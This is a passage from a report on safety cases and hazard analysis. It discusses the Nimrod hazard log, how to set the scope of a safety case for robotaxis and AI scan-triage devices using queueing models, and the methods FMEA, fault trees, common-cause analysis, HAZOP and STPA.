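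Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people notice gaps in fault trees (*Fault Trees: Sensitivity of Estimated Failure Probabilities to Problem Representation*, 1978). They showed participants a diagram of reasons a car might not start. It had six main branches, each with detailed causes underneath, and a seventh labelled "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch.

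Other participants received a version with three of the six main branches removed. Causes from the missing branches now belonged under "all other problems", so that figure should have risen sharply. These were the average estimates, in per cent:

| Branch | Full diagram | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 26.4 | 43.2 | Removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | Removed | 35.7 |
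| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | Removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | Removed | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | Removed |
| Vandalism and mischief | 5.1 | Removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| *What "all other" should have been* | *7.8* | *46.8* | *61.1* |

The last line adds the full-diagram estimates for the missing branches to the original 7.8%. In version A, 39 percentage points should have moved to "all other problems", but only about 6 did. In version B, about 15 of 53 did. Participants mostly spread the missing share among the branches still shown. Automotive technicians were also insensitive to the omissions, so knowledge of cars wasn't enough to prevent the effect.

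The figures may exaggerate how much people overlooked. Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, suggested that participants reinterpret the remaining branches to include some of the missing causes. For instance, someone might count a flat battery as a fault in the starting system.

A hazard log could still mislead its readers more than the diagram did. The diagram had a line for other problems, which gave people a reason to think about them, and a typical log has no such line. The experiment also removed whole categories that most drivers would recognise, but a connected hazard arises from a combination of two categories. A reader who sees both "fuel leak" and "hot duct" in the log may therefore feel that it covers the subject. This last point is an inference, since the experiment didn't test combinations.

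Nimrod's hazard log included H73, but the analysis behind that entry left out the relief valve and the conditions in which the crew used the duct. This omission was less obvious than a missing entry, because a reviewer who searched the log for "duct fire" would have found H73 and might have stopped looking.

### Work divided between teams

Different teams can look at the same system and produce very different lists of what might go wrong. In *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009) asked two groups of staff from hospitals in the same organisation to analyse how their hospitals used the same two antibiotics. Both groups used the same method, but only about 17% of the failures they identified appeared on both lists. The groups also scored the failures differently, so they would have worked on different problems first.

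Software researchers have found something similar when experts look for features that will confuse users. Hertzum and Jacobsen (2001), in *The Evaluator Effect*, reviewed studies in which several people examined the same system with the same method. Average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. These results make it hard to trust one team's list as complete, although confusing software features aren't safety hazards and two hospital groups are a very small sample.

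An obvious response is to use two teams and estimate what both missed from how much their lists overlap. Biologists count fish this way: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one team finds A hazards, the other finds B, and C appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

**N = A × B / C**

The formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find, which is unlikely for connected hazards. Suppose a system has 50 ordinary hazards and 50 connected ones (all the figures here are invented). Each team has a 60% chance of finding any ordinary hazard and a 10% chance of finding any connected one. On average each team finds 35 hazards, and 18.5 appear on both lists:

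35 × 35 / 18.5 ≈ 66

Together, the teams have found about 52 different hazards. About 48 remain, and about 40 of those are connected hazards. The teams would estimate that only about 15 remain, because the overlap between their findings consists almost entirely of hazards that were easy to find.

None of these studies tested whether teams miss hazards that span their work because no one is responsible for them. The evidence for that comes mainly from accidents. On the Nimrod, one company fitted the duct, another added the cooling pack and the refuelling equipment, and the safety case passed from a contractor to a government team partway through. BAE Systems could treat H73 as its customer's to finish, while the customer assumed that BAE Systems had already done the analysis. FlightGlobal reports that the Board of Inquiry listed the "overly optimistic" grading of having fuel and hot-air components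 in one bay as a contributing factor. That hazard involved both systems, so a specialist in either could reasonably have expected someone else to deal with it.

### Pressure to close entries

An open entry in a hazard log looks like unfinished work. A manager can close it by changing the design, which is expensive, or by grading the risk as acceptable, which may take one meeting. If senior staff measure progress by the number of open entries, both methods count as the same amount of progress.

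The Nimrod project team had financial reasons to prefer the cheaper method. Chapter 13 of the review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes the pressure on the Ministry of Defence's finances while the safety case was being prepared. The logistics organisation that supported equipment had a target of cutting its output costs by 20% in about five years. In a passage quoted by Aerossurance, a former senior officer told the review that ambitious staff had once needed to manage airworthiness well, but by 2004 they needed to control their spending instead.

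The safety case came more than 30 years after XV230 entered service in 1969, which made a bad result even less welcome. Kelly warned about safety cases written after the design is final, when admitting a serious problem means an expensive redesign or limits on the system's use. It is then easier to collect whatever favourable evidence exists and explain away the rest.

How much the budget contributed is still debatable. Haddon-Cave thought it played a major role, though he rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety". Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, thought his review didn't properly justify its criticism of "business" principles. Nobody has compared the Nimrod log with logs from similar projects under less financial pressure, so the budget's effect on the grading of H73 is plausible but not directly proven.

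Audits may not help, because an auditor can easily count closed entries without checking whether closing them was justified. Haddon-Cave cites a former railway inspector's evidence to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. The inspector said audits tended to "chase paper trails", and auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

### Leveson's charge and the replies

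Nancy Leveson, the MIT professor who developed STPA, argued in a 2011 paper that safety cases invite confirmation bias because their writers have to show that the system is safe. They look for supporting evidence and tend to interpret doubtful evidence favourably. She pointed out that the engineers who built the system have already tried to make it safe. In her view, a safety specialist adds most by trying to show that it is unsafe, which the designers are least likely to have done.

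She also made a broader claim about results: that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had seen "much higher accident rates".

Peter Wilkinson's review of Leveson's paper *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* accepts that confirmation bias is an important problem. Wilkinson says this is why regulators in Britain and Australia put so much emphasis on challenging the documents they receive, and he complains that Leveson gives too little attention to what a good regulator can do. He had helped to develop both countries' offshore regimes, so he knew them well but was also defending his own work.

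Wilkinson's reply to the accident claim is stronger. Leveson gave no source for the claim, and Wilkinson says published North Sea data don't support it. But those data can't settle the matter, because they start in the late 1990s and the safety case regime began earlier that decade, so they allow no comparison with the years before it. Industries also tend to adopt safety cases because they are dangerous or have just had a disaster, so a high accident rate could be the reason for the requirement rather than its result.

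Wilkinson also objects to the weight Leveson placed on Nimrod, which he regards as a seriously flawed example of a safety case regime. His criticism is fair if the question is how safety cases work on average. But Nimrod is hard to dismiss as evidence that a false safety case can get past a customer and an independent adviser.

Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra as evidence of benefits. The review found "good support" for the view that the offshore regulations had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies said that preparing a safety case was the first time they had thought about their operations in such a structured way. But the review covered *perceived* benefits, and companies could honestly report that they had learned a lot while remaining unaware of the hazards they had missed.

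Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) emphasise in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* how little evidence there is for or against safety cases. Their admission is notable because all three work on safety cases at the University of York.

Major accidents are too rare to show quickly whether safety cases work. Suppose an industry averages one every ten years, and safety cases would halve that rate (both figures are invented). If accidents happen independently, the probability of none in 20 years is about 14% if safety cases do nothing and 37% if they work. Twenty years without an accident would therefore be only modest evidence that they work, with a likelihood ratio of 2.7. Any change in technology or staffing during those years would make that evidence harder to interpret.

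Haddon-Cave criticized the Nimrod safety case but calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" so that authors would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. The Military Aviation Authority still calls its version an Air System Safety Case.

Leveson is right that asking someone to argue that a system is safe encourages them to look for supporting evidence, and Wilkinson, her main critic here, agrees that the resulting argument needs rigorous challenge. Leveson's claim about accident rates doesn't hold in the form she gave it, and no one has proven that other approaches avoid the problem. An engineer who checks a design against a detailed rulebook may be just as keen to see it pass, and the rulebook can omit a connected hazard as easily as a hazard log can.

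## Setting the scope of the safety case

Analysts can record a hazard only if they look where it arises. The system boundary separates what an analysis examines from what it takes as given. Someone usually draws it before the hazard analysis begins. An analyst who drew it tightly around the Nimrod's hot-air duct would have had no reason to study a fuel valve elsewhere in the aircraft.

Setting the scope of a safety case means deciding which losses count, who and what to include, which phases of use to cover, whether to cover one unit or a fleet, and which assumptions remain. Losses are a sensible starting point because they affect which people and services the analysis has to include.

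### Whose losses count

A safety case that counts only injuries from crashes would not count a robotaxi blocking a fire engine as harm. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's emergency services counted at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, a figure the fire department later raised to 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents injured a person, so a safety case limited to proven injuries could leave out all 74.

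A total can also hide who is harmed. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. In a city with 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, total deaths would fall to 50 but pedestrian deaths would rise to 40. A safety case that reported only the total would show a large improvement, and pedestrians would reasonably object.

Location matters too. Eleven of the 74 San Francisco cases happened around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. Emergency calls are especially frequent there, so the count doesn't show that robotaxis behaved worse than elsewhere, but residents still face more of the risk.

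A practical first step is to list every group the system could affect and what each could lose. Whoever writes the case may still leave some losses out, but has to give a reason that a reviewer can challenge.

### Who and what is inside

If a safety case relies on someone to respond to a failure, its scope should include that person and whatever they need to respond. For a robotaxi, this includes the remote staff, the recovery crew and the mobile network. Koopman and Widen mention a mass stranding that people attributed to a mobile network overloaded during a concert, which was not on the street where the cars stopped. An analyst who studied only the cars and their street would have missed this possible cause.

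Standards leave room for choice in setting the scope. ISO 26262 calls the thing under analysis the "item". Koopman and Widen take this to mean the vehicle and the infrastructure that supports it on the road, but they acknowledge that the standard allows other readings. They also warn that companies concerned mainly with compliance have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest reading.

### Phases of use, and one unit or many

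A system can be safe in normal use but dangerous while recovering from a fault. In the insulin pump case, a blocked tube falls under the hazard of high blood sugar because the patient gets too little insulin. But when the blockage clears, insulin trapped in the tube may reach the patient all at once and cause low blood sugar. Recovery therefore connects two hazards that have separate arguments in the safety case.

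Degraded operation, maintenance and updates need the same attention. A nurse might change the pump's reservoir while the tube is still attached to the patient, or a software update might reset the dose limit.

The analyst must also decide whether the case covers one unit or all of them. Suppose two hospitals each have 200 pumps and 10 spares. In the first, pumps fail independently, each about once in 1,000 days, so staff replace one roughly every five days. In the second, pumps fail only when a faulty update stops all 200 at once, which also happens about once in 1,000 days. Each pump is equally reliable in both hospitals, but when the update fails in the second, 190 patients have no working pump. Waymo's San Francisco outage was a failure of this second type.

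### Assumptions and their owners

Anything outside the boundary enters the safety case as an assumption. An assumption register lists each assumption with a named owner and an observation that would show it to be false. The Nimrod safety case assumed that the duct was in use only during engine start. A register could have named the person responsible for flight procedures as the owner, and "crews use the duct at other times" as the observation that would disprove the assumption. One conversation with a flight engineer could then have established whether it was true.

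The owner of an assumption needs access to the relevant evidence and the power to act on it. An engineer at a medical device company can't own the assumption that a hospital will employ enough radiologists. If nobody suitable will own an assumption, the analyst should move its subject inside the boundary and examine it.

### A worked example: AI triage of medical scans

Many hospitals read scans in the order they arrive, according to *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*. An AI triage device checks each new scan for signs of an urgent condition and moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 such devices in the past decade.

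The expected failure is that the device misses an urgent scan. If the safety case covers only the device, this failure looks harmless because the scan stays in the normal queue, so the patient seems no worse off than without the device.

Including the reading room in the safety case reveals that the missed scan waits behind every flagged scan, including those that arrive while it waits. In a hypothetical department, one radiologist reads scans that arrive at random, 4.8 an hour on average. Reading times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long) with an average of 10 minutes, so the radiologist is busy 80% of the time. The device flags 20% of scans, and the radiologist always finishes the current scan before turning to a flagged one.

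Without the device, the average wait is 40 minutes. With it, flagged scans wait about 9.5 minutes. If flagged scans take as long to read as the others, the wait for the rest is:

**wait in arrival order ÷ (1 − share of the radiologist's time spent on flagged scans)**

The radiologist is busy 80% of the time and spends 20% of that on flagged scans, which is 16% of the total time. Unflagged scans therefore wait 40 ÷ 0.84, or about 47.6 minutes. The average wait over all scans is still 40 minutes, because the device changes the order of work without adding any reading time.

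A delay of 7.6 minutes may be an acceptable price for getting other urgent patients seen half an hour sooner. But it grows when the department is busier or the device raises more false alarms:

| Radiologist busy | Scans flagged | Wait without device | Flagged scans wait | Unflagged scans wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 40 min | 9.5 min | 47.6 min |
| 80% | 40% | 40 min | 11.8 min | 58.8 min |
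| 95% | 20% | 190 min | 11.7 min | 234.6 min |

In the last row, fewer than one extra scan an hour raises the delay caused by a missed scan from 7.6 minutes to about 45. False alarms also matter more than a device-level analysis would suggest. To the device maker, a false alarm means only that the radiologist takes a quick look at a healthy patient's scan, but in the reading room it also lengthens the wait for every urgent scan that the device missed.

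#### What the FDA's researchers found

FDA researchers Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of queueing mathematics in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* to model a department much like the one above, except that a flagged scan interrupts the radiologist. In their model, patients with the target disease waited about 36 minutes less on average. Another passage in the paper gives the saving as about an hour, which can't be right if the average wait without the device is 40 minutes. The researchers left patients with other urgent conditions for later work.

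*A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) then included patients with urgent conditions that no device was looking for. One simulation had three urgent brain conditions and two devices, each targeting a different condition. Patients with the two targeted conditions waited less, while those with the third, a type of bleeding around the brain, waited significantly longer. Leaving the third group out of the simulation barely changed the benefit to the other two, so a study of only the targeted patients would not have shown the delay.

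In a simpler simulation with one device, the researchers varied how readily it flagged scans. Once the false-alarm rate passed about 20%, the benefit to targeted patients shrank, and the delay for patients with an untargeted type of bleeding grew from less than 15 minutes to about 50. The model had one radiologist, a setup that shows the largest likely effects, and nobody has yet confirmed the results in a hospital with several devices.

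Evidence from a real hospital covers only the benefit. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, compared reports on chest scans before and after the hospital introduced a device that looks for blood clots in the lungs. During working hours, reports on scans with clots arrived 22 minutes sooner on average. Turnaround didn't change significantly at nights and weekends, when fewer scans arrived. The researchers discarded about a third of the original records because their times were impossible. They measured turnaround only for patients with clots, so the study can't show whether other patients waited longer.

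The benefits can be large. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a hospital where the median time to detect bleeding in the brain fell from 512 minutes to 19. A wider boundary is no argument against triage devices, but it gives the hospital a reason to measure the waits of unflagged patients and limit the load on its radiologists. Its assumption register might begin like this:

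| Assumption | Owner | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist is busy no more than 80% of the time | Head of radiology | Unflagged scans wait more than 50 minutes on average in any week |
| The device flags no more than 20% of scans | Device maker | The weekly share exceeds 20% |
| Doctors phone the reading room about urgent conditions the device doesn't look for | Head of the emergency department | A monthly check finds an urgent scan that waited without a call |
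| Staff notice within ten minutes when the device stops working | Hospital IT manager | An unannounced test takes longer |

A weekly average could hide one afternoon of very long waits, so the head of radiology might also want an alert whenever any scan has waited two hours.

### Splitting a case into modules

Engineers often divide a large safety case into modules so that each team can write and update its own part. The device maker might write one module about the triage software, and the hospital another about the reading room. This saves work, but the safety case can miss links between hazards in different modules.

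Suppose the device module guarantees that the software flags 90% of scans showing the target condition, and the hospital's reading-room module includes the assumption that an unflagged scan waits no longer than before. That assumption is false, and nothing in the device module supports it, though both teams may have done careful work.

To fix this, each team states what its module guarantees and assumes, in terms the other team can check. Someone then checks that every assumption has a matching guarantee. Here the maker could guarantee that the device flags at most 20% of scans, and the hospital could guarantee that the radiologist is busy at most 80% of the time. In the model above, these two guarantees keep the average wait for an unflagged scan to at most about 48 minutes. An assumption with no matching guarantee goes into the register or back to the analysts.

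Guarantees should also cover what the device does when it fails. For example, the maker might promise that if the software stops, the device will raise an alarm and return the queue to arrival order. Without that promise, radiologists might keep taking scans from the top of the list, believing the device had sorted them.

ISO 26262 has a similar arrangement for suppliers who develop a component without knowing which vehicle will use it. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle, and the carmaker has to check that they hold.

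Matching guarantees in pairs won't reveal everything that the modules share. In Gleirscher and Carlan's train door example, one branch of the argument covers a train departing with open doors, and another covers a controller that miscalculates the door's position. Both branches rely on the same design change, "robust sensors". If the sensors are less robust than expected, both branches become weaker. A reviewer who reads one branch at a time could mistake the two for independent protections. A separate list of what the modules share, such as sensors, power supplies, networks and software, makes these common dependencies easier to see.

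### What the standards require on linked failures

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) says safety cases have been best practice for autonomous vehicles since UL 4600 was published in 2020. UL 4600, ISO 26262 and ARP4761A (the 2023 edition of the aviation industry's guidance on safety assessment) all address linked failures, but within different boundaries.

| Document | What it asks for | What may remain outside |
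|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | A case that covers many types of loss, with long lists of matters to consider | Whatever the author can justify leaving out |
| ISO 26262 | Analysis of dependent failures where the design relies on parts being independent | Harm from a vehicle that works as designed |
| ARP4761A | Analysis of shared causes and of effects that cascade between aircraft systems | Services on the ground, which appear mainly as assumptions |

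ISO 26262 divides dependent failures into cascading failures, where one part's failure causes another's, and common-cause failures. A design may need "freedom from interference", which means that no dangerous failure cascades from one part to another, or "independence", which also rules out dangerous common-cause failures. If a carmaker meets one strict requirement with two channels built to a lower safety level, it has to show that the channels are independent.

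This work is demanding, but it analyses malfunctions, and a robotaxi that stops as designed and blocks an ambulance hasn't malfunctioned. Koopman and Widen add that ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require developers to examine how the risks from unrelated hazards affect each other, or to calculate the total risk.

Under ARP4761A, analysts should consider equipment that shares a space, outside events such as a fire or a burst tyre, and errors repeated in supposedly independent parts. The 2023 edition added a method for tracing the effects of one failure through other systems. This method could reveal problems such as a single sensor triggering both MCAS and several cockpit alerts.

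UL 4600 has the widest boundary of the three, partly because it defines loss broadly. It strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole system. It also requires companies to track safety performance indicators while the system is in use, and these could be the disproofs in an assumption register. However, whoever writes the case decides what "acceptable" means and which methods to use, so the result depends on their judgement and on how strongly an assessor challenges it.

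### Zoox's published framework

In August 2026, the Amazon-owned robotaxi company Zoox published the framework behind its safety case. Zoox (2026) combines the risks from its driving software, its vehicles and its operations into one measure, the estimated number of miles per collision, injury or death. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* quotes the executive in charge of system design: "We add all the risk up". Zoox updates the estimate before any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or procedures, and makes the change only if the estimate meets its targets.

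Zoox's safety case extends beyond the vehicle to include mistakes by remote staff and faults in their tools. Zoox uses STPA to look for hazards in remote assistance. It also acknowledges that its main measure doesn't adequately cover rare situations, which it tests separately.

However, the main measure counts only harm to people involved in a collision, so, like Waymo's crash rates, it would miss harm from a delayed ambulance. Zoox also tracks near misses, traffic violations and "operational safety metrics", which might include such delays. But the published framework doesn't mention blocked emergency crews, fleet-wide stops or common causes. It describes how a vehicle reaches a safe state after a fault, but not how the company then gets it out of the road.

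Fleet growth is another difficulty because it can increase the number of vehicles that one network failure could strand without changing miles per collision. Zoox has 105 vehicles, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). Federal approval allows it to deploy up to 2,500 a year for two years, according to OECD's *Amazon's Zoox Receives First U.S. Approval for Paid Robotaxi Service* (2026). At that scale, one failure could strand more than twenty times as many vehicles as it could with the current fleet.

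Adding up risks gives the right total only if the estimates account for how the risks are linked. Heavy smoke, for instance, could confuse a vehicle's sensors and also give the remote helper a useless picture. According to The Next Web, Zoox recalled all its robotaxis three weeks before the framework appeared, because one missed thick smoke in Las Vegas and entered the scene of a fire.

Zoox deserves credit for publishing enough detail for outsiders to criticise, and its internal analyses may cover some of these hazards. But The Next Web notes that the company doesn't give its numerical target or its current result, so outsiders can examine the scope of the safety case but can't check whether the fleet meets the target.

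### The cost of a wide boundary, and when to stop

Each addition to the analysis creates more possible links, and the combinations multiply as quickly as they did for the experimental braking system. The analysis also has no obvious stopping point. Koopman and Widen point out that robotaxis might draw passengers away from public transport, which is much safer per mile than driving, and so increase deaths even if the robotaxis were as safe as human drivers. A vehicle engineer can do little about that, though it may be a good question for a city government.

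Koopman and Widen think that analysing every hazard in the wider road system is usually beyond a developer's resources. They prefer rules that limit what the vehicle may do. A rule might require it to leave the traffic lane whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, or to avoid a street where another robotaxi is already stuck. Such rules take fewer resources than a full analysis, and an assessor can test them. But someone has to think of the problem before writing the rule, and the rule may create a new hazard, such as a car that clears the lane by stopping in front of a fire hydrant.

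One workable stopping rule is to widen the boundary in each direction until either a suitable owner outside it has accepted the remaining assumption and is monitoring it, or the harm would be tolerable even if the suspected link were certain.

The second condition can save a lot of analysis. Suppose the triage device is out of action for two hours a year, and the phones that doctors use to report urgent cases might fail at the same time. At 4.8 scans an hour, one in ten of them urgent, about one urgent scan a year arrives during an outage. If the hospital can tolerate a delay to one such scan a year, it doesn't need to work out how often the phones would fail too. The taxi company does need to find out how often ambulances need the lane, because assuming that every one of its 100,000 stops blocks an ambulance gives an unrealistically high figure.

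This shortcut works only if the outage estimate is right. A single two-day network failure would affect about 23 urgent scans, so the hospital should include long outages in the estimate before it decides to stop. It should also reconsider the boundary whenever an assumption proves false or the system grows, since a link that was tolerable with one triage device or 105 robotaxis may not be with many more.

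## Hazard analyses that trace linked failures

A wider boundary gives analysts more to search, and their method affects which links they find. In some methods, they start with a part and work out what its failure would do. In others, they start with an accident, a shared location or a command.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

A failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a list of the system's parts. For each part, the analyst writes down the ways it could fail, the immediate effect, the effect on the whole system and how anyone would notice the failure. Many teams also score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. The output is a table with one row for each failure mode.

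Suppose a robotaxi contacts its remote assistants through two modems, either of which is enough. A shortened FMEA might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Immediate effect | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modem 1 | Stops transmitting | Modem 2 carries all messages | None |
| Modem 2 | Stops transmitting | Modem 1 carries all messages | None |
| Power supply for both modems | No output | Both modems stop | No contact with remote assistants |

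FMEA works well for the power supply, because a single failure there has an obvious effect. It works less well for the modems, because each row of the table describes one failure with everything else working, so no row covers the loss of both. If nobody notices that modem 1 has failed, the car may drive for weeks with no backup while the table still lists the effect as "none".

The analyst can also leave out how long a failure lasts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that an automated car can miss an obstacle in a single camera frame and make up for it by braking harder a moment later. If the car keeps missing the obstacle, it crashes. A row labeled only "obstacle missed" doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

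Another problem with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is its length. In 2013, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry, presented its study of six hazard analysis methods to advisers of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In the NRC's transcript, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), EPRI's project manager says an FMEA might run to 1,000 pages, many of them about failures that don't affect safety. He guesses that starting from the serious outcomes might cut that to 100 pages.

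### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree starts with the serious outcome. The analyst chooses an unwanted "top event" and works down to its causes. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must happen. This is the tree for the robotaxi's modems:

- **The car loses contact with its assistants** (AND)
  - **Modem 1 is silent** (OR)
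    - Modem 1 fails
    - The power supply fails
  - **Modem 2 is silent** (OR)
    - Modem 2 fails
    - The power supply fails

A cut set is a combination of failures that causes the top event. It is minimal if every failure in it is necessary. With M1 and M2 for the modems and P for the power supply, the tree simplifies as follows:

**(M1 OR P) AND (M2 OR P) = P OR (M1 AND M2)**

The minimal cut sets are therefore {P} and {M1, M2}. The first contains only one failure because the modems share a supply. If each modem had its own supply, there would be four minimal cut sets, each with two failures.

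Suppose a car has two modems that each fail on 1 trip in 1,000, and a power supply fails on 1 in 10,000. If each modem has its own supply, the car loses contact on about 1.2 trips in a million. If they share one, it loses contact on about 101 in a million, or 83 times as often. A reviewer who has time for only one check should look for cut sets with a single member, where one failure is enough to cause the hazard.

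Errors in the tree carry through to the calculation. If an analyst labels the supply "P1" in one branch and "P2" in the other, not realising they are the same unit, the calculation will give four pairs of failures and miss that losing the supply is enough on its own. A tree also covers only the causes of its own top event. A tree for lost contact would not include San Francisco's backlog of requests, because a car can have a working connection and still wait minutes for an answer.

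### Common-cause analysis in aviation

Aircraft designers check separately for causes that can make several parts fail at once. This common-cause analysis traditionally consists of three studies, and designers use the results to update the fault trees and the design.

**Zonal safety analysis** covers hazards that arise because parts are close together. The analyst divides the aircraft into zones, lists everything installed in each one, and asks how a leak, heat or a loose part from one item could affect those around it. The analyst works from drawings, mock-ups and, eventually, the aircraft itself. On the Nimrod, this would have listed the fuel pipes and the hot duct together, even though they belonged to different systems.

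**Particular risks analysis** covers events that can affect several systems at once, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or a disintegrating engine. For each event, the analyst traces everything it could damage. In 1989, the fan disk in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems. An analyst who treated those systems as independent in a fault tree would count them as strong protection.

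**Common mode analysis** looks for failures caused by shared design, manufacture or maintenance. The analyst goes to each AND gate in the fault tree and asks what could make all its inputs fail together. On Ariane 501, the main and backup guidance units would have been inputs to one of these gates, and the analyst would have found that they could fail together because they ran the same software.

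These studies depend on someone recognising the shared cause. An analyst working through a standard list of outside events might never consider a citywide power cut, because aircraft don't normally depend on city power in flight. The studies also focus on things that break or get damaged, so they are less useful when every part works but the parts interact badly.

### Hazard and operability studies

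A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured meeting. The team needs a description of what each part of the design should do and a list of guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". A facilitator applies each word to each intended function to identify possible deviations, and the team discusses their causes and consequences. The team records all of these in a worksheet, along with actions.

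Czarnecki and Kuwajima apply guide words to automated braking. For a car that should brake for a stationary vehicle ahead, the results include:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| No | The car stops braking while it still needs to | It hits the vehicle ahead |
| Less | The car brakes too gently | It hits the vehicle ahead |
| More | The car brakes too hard | The vehicle behind hits it |

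The last row is useful because an analyst who thinks of stopping as the safe response could easily leave it out.

British chemical companies developed HAZOP for process plants, where the intended function is often a flow through a pipe. When a member of the NRC's advisory committee asked whether the same guide words were enough for digital control systems, EPRI's team said they couldn't tell without much more research. Their facilitator, who used HAZOP on nuclear submarines, knew of no case where the guide words had been inadequate.

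A more basic limitation is that guide words help a team find departures from the intended behaviour, so the team may miss a hazard when the intended behaviour is itself wrong. For example, a team doing a HAZOP could overlook the hazard of a robotaxi that stops in its lane and waits for help, because the vehicle is behaving exactly as specified.

### What three methods found in one control system

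EPRI tried several hazard analysis methods on the controls for a power plant's circulating water pumps, which cool the condenser that turns used steam back into water. The plant needed four pumps to operate at full power. Engineers with about 30 years' experience of FMEA analysed the controls but didn't list a failure of the backplane, the circuit board that connects the modules in a control cabinet.

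The fault tree showed that although several pumps had to stop before the plant lost too much cooling, some pairs of control components could stop enough of them. This was partly because the valves at the pump outlets closed by default when they lost their signal. HAZOP then showed how a pair could fail together. When the team asked what could cause "no signal" in the communication modules, they identified the backplane, which could disable two modules at once.

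This had already happened at a real plant. One communication module failed, and technicians opened the cabinet to remove it. Somebody dropped a screw, which shorted the backplane and disabled the other module. Valves closed, and the plant shut down. The first failure led to the second, because the technicians would not otherwise have been working in the cabinet.

The comparison wasn't a clean test of the methods. The HAZOP team knew about the event beforehand and needed the facilitator to take them through the method at least twice. Bruce Geddes, one of EPRI's presenters, said the engineers could and should have included the backplane in their FMEA. FMEA can cover a shared part like this, as it did with the modems' power supply, but only if someone lists it.

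### The steps of STPA

In 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent bad angle-of-attack readings to the flight control system, which abruptly pitched the nose down. Fifty-three people went to hospital, 12 of them with serious injuries. Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues (2020) include this in a report for the FAA, *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems*, as an example of an accident in which one part produces an error and the parts that receive it respond as designed. They suggest the design was at fault because the flight control system didn't adequately check whether the readings were reasonable.

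System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is meant to find this kind of hazard. It treats safety as a problem of control, so the analyst studies commands and feedback as well as broken parts. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps.

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** A loss is anything the people affected would find unacceptable, such as a death or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. The handbook recommends no more than seven to ten hazards at this stage, because gaps are harder to see in a long list.
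2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows who or what controls each process. Controllers can be software, people or whole organisations. Arrows down are commands, and arrows up are feedback. An arrow means only that a command can be sent, so the analyst must still ask what happens if nobody receives or follows it.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command and asks when it would create a hazard to withhold it; to give it; to give it too early, too late or out of order; or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
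4. **Write the causal scenarios.** These explain why a controller might act unsafely, and why a safe command might not take effect.

The description of an unsafe control action has to include its context. For example, "the automatic brake controller applies the brakes during a normal take-off" is unsafe, although the same command is necessary after landing. The controller might do this because it has failed, follows bad rules, or has received a bad command from another controller. It might also do this because its model of the situation, which the handbook calls its "process model", is wrong, as it was in the A330's flight control system.

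STPA is a worst-case method. Its handbook tells analysts to keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard should prevent the harm, because the safeguard may not work. An analyst following this rule couldn't drop an unwanted nose-down command on the grounds that pilots would correct it.

### A robotaxi fleet in a power cut

Pimentel and Guska (2026) applied STPA to the kind of outage that stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco. Both work for the consultancy Omnex, and they presented the study, *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, at an MIT workshop in March 2026. STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.

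The analysis starts with four losses: congestion at junctions, blocked emergency crews, crashes and injured pedestrians. A robotaxi stopped in a lane that other people need is a hazard that could lead to both congestion and blocked emergency crews.

In Pimentel and Guska's control structure, the fleet operator directs the remote operators, who in turn advise the cars. Every instruction travels over a wireless link, as do the camera pictures the remote operators rely on. The cars can observe traffic lights, pedestrians and other drivers but can't control them. One diagram shows a single car with one remote operator, and another shows many cars sharing a team. The second is essential because cars may have to queue for help only when they share operators.

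One of their unsafe control actions is "timid driving behavior", which is too vague by the handbook's standards because it includes neither a command nor a context. Another is a remote operator reporting that a red light is green. The table below is an illustrative analysis of a remote operator's command for a waiting car to proceed.

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
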